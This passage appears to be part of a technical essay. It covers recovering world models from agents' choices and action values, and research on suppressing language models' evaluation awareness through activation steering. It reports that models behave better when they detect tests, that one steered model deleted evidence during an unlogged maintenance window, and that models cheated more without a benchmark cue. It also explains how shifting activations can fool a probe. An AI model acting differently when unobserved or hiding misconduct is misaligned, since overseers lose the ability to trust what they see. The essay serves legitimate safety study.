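An agent might avoid revealing what it has learned by tossing a coin. Faced with two bets, a coin-tosser achieves at least half the best possible chance of success, whatever the probabilities are, so its choices reveal nothing. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that this works only for agents with a failure rate of 50% or more. Below that, a randomising agent must favour the better bet when the difference is large enough. With m tries at the action, which require a depth of 2m + 1, the error is at most

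√(2p(1 − p)L / m) + 2L / (3m) + 1 / m, where L = ln(2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ))

In the earlier example with a depth of 101 and a failure rate of 10%, this allows an error of 0.11 instead of 0.07.

Cifuentes also extends the result to agents that can't fully observe the world. It holds even for a robot that can never tell where it is because every room in its building looks the same. This is possible because the goals in the proof have no deadline, so a robot that wanders at random will eventually reach the right room and try the door as often as necessary. The robot needs knowledge only for its first choice, between the two bets, and it may win its bet without ever finding out.

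The result depends on stating the goals in terms of the real rooms. If the goals mention only what the robot observes, and the robot observes the same thing everywhere, it can be a perfect agent without knowing anything about the building. Designers might therefore be able to keep some facts out of a network by giving it only goals about things it can observe. Cifuentes leaves open which facts an outsider could still recover from such an agent.

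The bets can also be much simpler. The robot might choose between betting on one success and betting on several failures in a row. With p at 0.3, it prefers three failures (probability 0.7³ = 0.343) to one success, but prefers one success to four failures (probability 0.24). These two choices alone show that p is between 28% and 32%.

Richens and colleagues used simple bets like these in an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, then estimated the probabilities from the agents' choices. With the deepest goals, the average error was 0.155 for the agents with the least training and 0.031 for those with the most. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. These agents planned with explicit world models. The method didn't use those models, but the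 experiment doesn't show that a network without one would learn the same facts.

### Rebuilding a model from values

Richens and colleagues prove, however, that an agent that looks only one step ahead can be perfect at every goal about the next state without revealing any limit on any single probability. If two buttons are equally likely to open a door, pressing either is a perfect choice, whether that likelihood is 1% or 99%. The agent's choices can show that one button is at least as likely as the other to open the door, but not how likely either is to open it.

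An interface of action values supplies the missing numbers. When only the next state matters, the usual formula for the value of action a in state s becomes

Q(s, a) = Σ P(x given s, a) × R(x)

where x runs over the possible next states and R(x) is the reward for reaching x. If the reward is 1 for one state, s', and 0 for every other, all the terms but one disappear:

Q(s, a) = P(s' given s, a)

The action value is then the probability itself. Suppose a delivery robot can end up in a dock, a corridor or a stairwell, and its planner asks for values under three different goals:

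| The only state with a reward of 1 | Value of turning left | Value of turning right |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Corridor | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Stairwell | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Each column lists all the probabilities for one action. These must add up to 1, so the third goal isn't necessary. If the planner queries the values in all three starting states, two goals are enough to rebuild the whole model. In the world with 20 states, 19 goals would be enough.

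With a single fixed goal, the planner learns much less. If the dock is worth 10, the corridor 4 and the stairwell 0, turning left has a value of 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.8. A 78% chance of the dock and a 22% chance of the stairwell would give the same value, as would about a 63% chance of the dock and a 37% chance of the corridor. The value therefore shows only that the chance of ending up in the stairwell is between 0 and 22%. MuZero's search is similarly limited, because all its values concern success at one game.

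A second goal removes the uncertainty. If the corridor is worth 10 and everything else is worth 0, turning left has a value of 2. The chance of the corridor is therefore 20%, which leaves 70% for the dock and 10% for the stairwell. The new goal can't just double every reward or add the same amount to each one, because that would give the planner no new information.

The method also works when values include later rewards. If a planner can query the values in every state, the transition probabilities are the only unknowns in the Bellman update, and each goal adds another equation that can be used to solve for them.

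Whether action values hide a fact therefore depends on who sets the goals. If the purchasing program could set its own, it could assign a reward of 1 to a flood and 0 to every other outcome, then request the value of ordering from supplier A. That value would be 0.1, the probability of a flood, even though the program had no access to information about the flood plain. Rounding the values would hide small probabilities only if the designers also limited the rewards, because the program could otherwise raise the reward for a flood to 1,000.

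### Suppressing the fact that a model is being tested

Some developers have tried to stop a fact from affecting a network's choices without removing the fact from its input. Language models can often detect that a prompt is a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. To find out how much this fact influences a model, developers suppress the model's internal representation of it and see what changes.

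Each layer of a network produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token of text. Researchers look for a direction in these activations that corresponds to an idea. One way is to give the model two nearly identical sentences, one describing a scenario as fictional and the other describing it as real, and subtract one set of activations from the other. To suppress the idea, they subtract a multiple of that direction from the activations while the model runs.

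Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a 2025 report on the model's abilities and safety, describes an experiment with 14 directions in the model's activations. Four came from pairs of sentences, and ten came from a tool that breaks activations into patterns people can label, such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The researchers gave the model 100 invented scenarios with an opportunity for misconduct. With none of the directions suppressed, the model in more than 80% of cases mentioned being tested, and it never misbehaved.

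Suppressing any of the directions made the model mention tests much less often. Most directions caused misconduct in 1–5% of scenarios or not at all, and none caused it in more than 8–9%. The researchers also suppressed ten random patterns of the same size as the labelled ones. This reduced mentions of testing by a smaller amount and caused no misconduct, so the results are probably not just caused by disturbing the network. The directions taken from pairs of sentences varied in size, so the random patterns are a weaker comparison for them.

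In one scenario, the model plays a company's AI assistant that has been sharing the company's confidential techniques with students. A compliance scan could soon expose this, but the assistant can delete the evidence during a maintenance period, when nobody will log the deletion. The unaltered model refused. After the researchers suppressed the model's distinction between a test and an ordinary conversation, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. The fact that the scenario was a test may therefore have influenced the original refusal, even though the model hadn't mentioned it.

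The effect depended heavily on the situation. Suppression raised misconduct from zero to a few percent in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, but misconduct stayed at zero in scenarios about financial crime. In longer conversations with an automated auditor, suppressing some directions made the model more willing to go along with harmful instructions, but it didn't pursue harmful goals unprompted. In one conversation, the model trained a system on data marked "do not use" while stating that this broke the rules, so suppression had changed its choice without removing its knowledge of the rule.

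Anthropic concludes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaves well partly because it recognises when it is being tested. But the older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the original 100 scenarios without any suppression, more often than Sonnet 4.5 did with any one of the 14 directions suppressed. Sonnet 4.5's improvement therefore can't be due only to recognising tests.

### Side effects and results from newer models

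Subtracting too little from the activations has no visible effect, and subtracting too much makes the model incoherent. The researchers adjusted the strength of the subtraction by hand to get the largest effects they could without serious damage, and they excluded responses that a classifier marked as garbled. Their figures are therefore closer to the method's maximum effect than to its typical effect.

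Milder damage is harder to rule out. The model deleted the files without reasoning aloud about whether it should, which an unaltered model usually does when it misbehaves in these scenarios. Suppression may have made it carry out whatever actions were available without thinking about the ethics, or may just have weakened its reasoning. A direction might also combine the ideas "this is a test" and "behave ethically", in which case suppressing it would cause misconduct even if awareness of the test had no influence. The researchers consider this unlikely, because neither the pairs of sentences nor the labelled patterns refer to good or bad behaviour.

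Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of that model's system card, suppression made the model more cooperative with people trying to misuse it but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

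The November 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.2 uses a different measure, in which a judge reads a record of the model's internal states and decides whether awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. The judge found this in 43% of audit conversations, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how, or how much, the awareness changed those choices. A count of affected conversations can't show whether the model behaved better or worse in them.

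### Whether the fact is gone

A model that stops mentioning a fact may still represent it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tested whether six models with public weights represent the difference between tests and ordinary use. They built a probe, which scores how far a model's activations point in a chosen direction. At the best layer, the probe scored a test question higher than an ordinary chat message more than 70% of the time for every model. Test questions also differ from ordinary chats in style, which may account for some of this. Yet a judge found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test questions. The probe's scores also poorly predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test, and for most of the models they did no better than scores from a random direction.

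A probe can also fail to detect that a prompt is a test. In one of the six models, Nemotron3-49B, the activations for a prompt's last token separated tests from chats only in the earliest layers. When Heidari and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens, the middle layers separated them too. A developer who checked only the last token could have concluded that the model had lost the distinction.

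Subtracting the same amount from every activation can stop a probe from detecting tests without removing the information that distinguishes them from ordinary use. Suppose a probe gives tests a score of 5 and ordinary messages a score of 2, and counts anything above 3.5 as a test. If the subtraction lowers both scores by 4, to 1 and −2, the probe classifies everything as ordinary use, but the gap between the scores is still 3. Later layers can still use that gap, although the shift may change how they respond to it. The prompt also still contains the clues that identified the test, and the network may represent them in other directions that nobody has suppressed.

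Heidari and colleagues also pushed activations towards the "test" side in four models, which made three of them mention testing more often. Pushing the other way didn't reliably reduce mentions, because there were hardly any to begin with. Strong pushes in some layers made one model, Qwen3-32B, return empty responses.

A more direct check, and one that matches the idea of noninterference, is to change the fact and see whether the choice changes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this for a task on which models were known to cheat, by adding a line to the prompt that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rates were 57% and 53%. The results are tentative and come from a single task, but the same comparison could test suppression.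 If the method kept the fact from affecting the choice, adding the line would not change how often the suppressed model cheated, even if a probe could still detect the fact.
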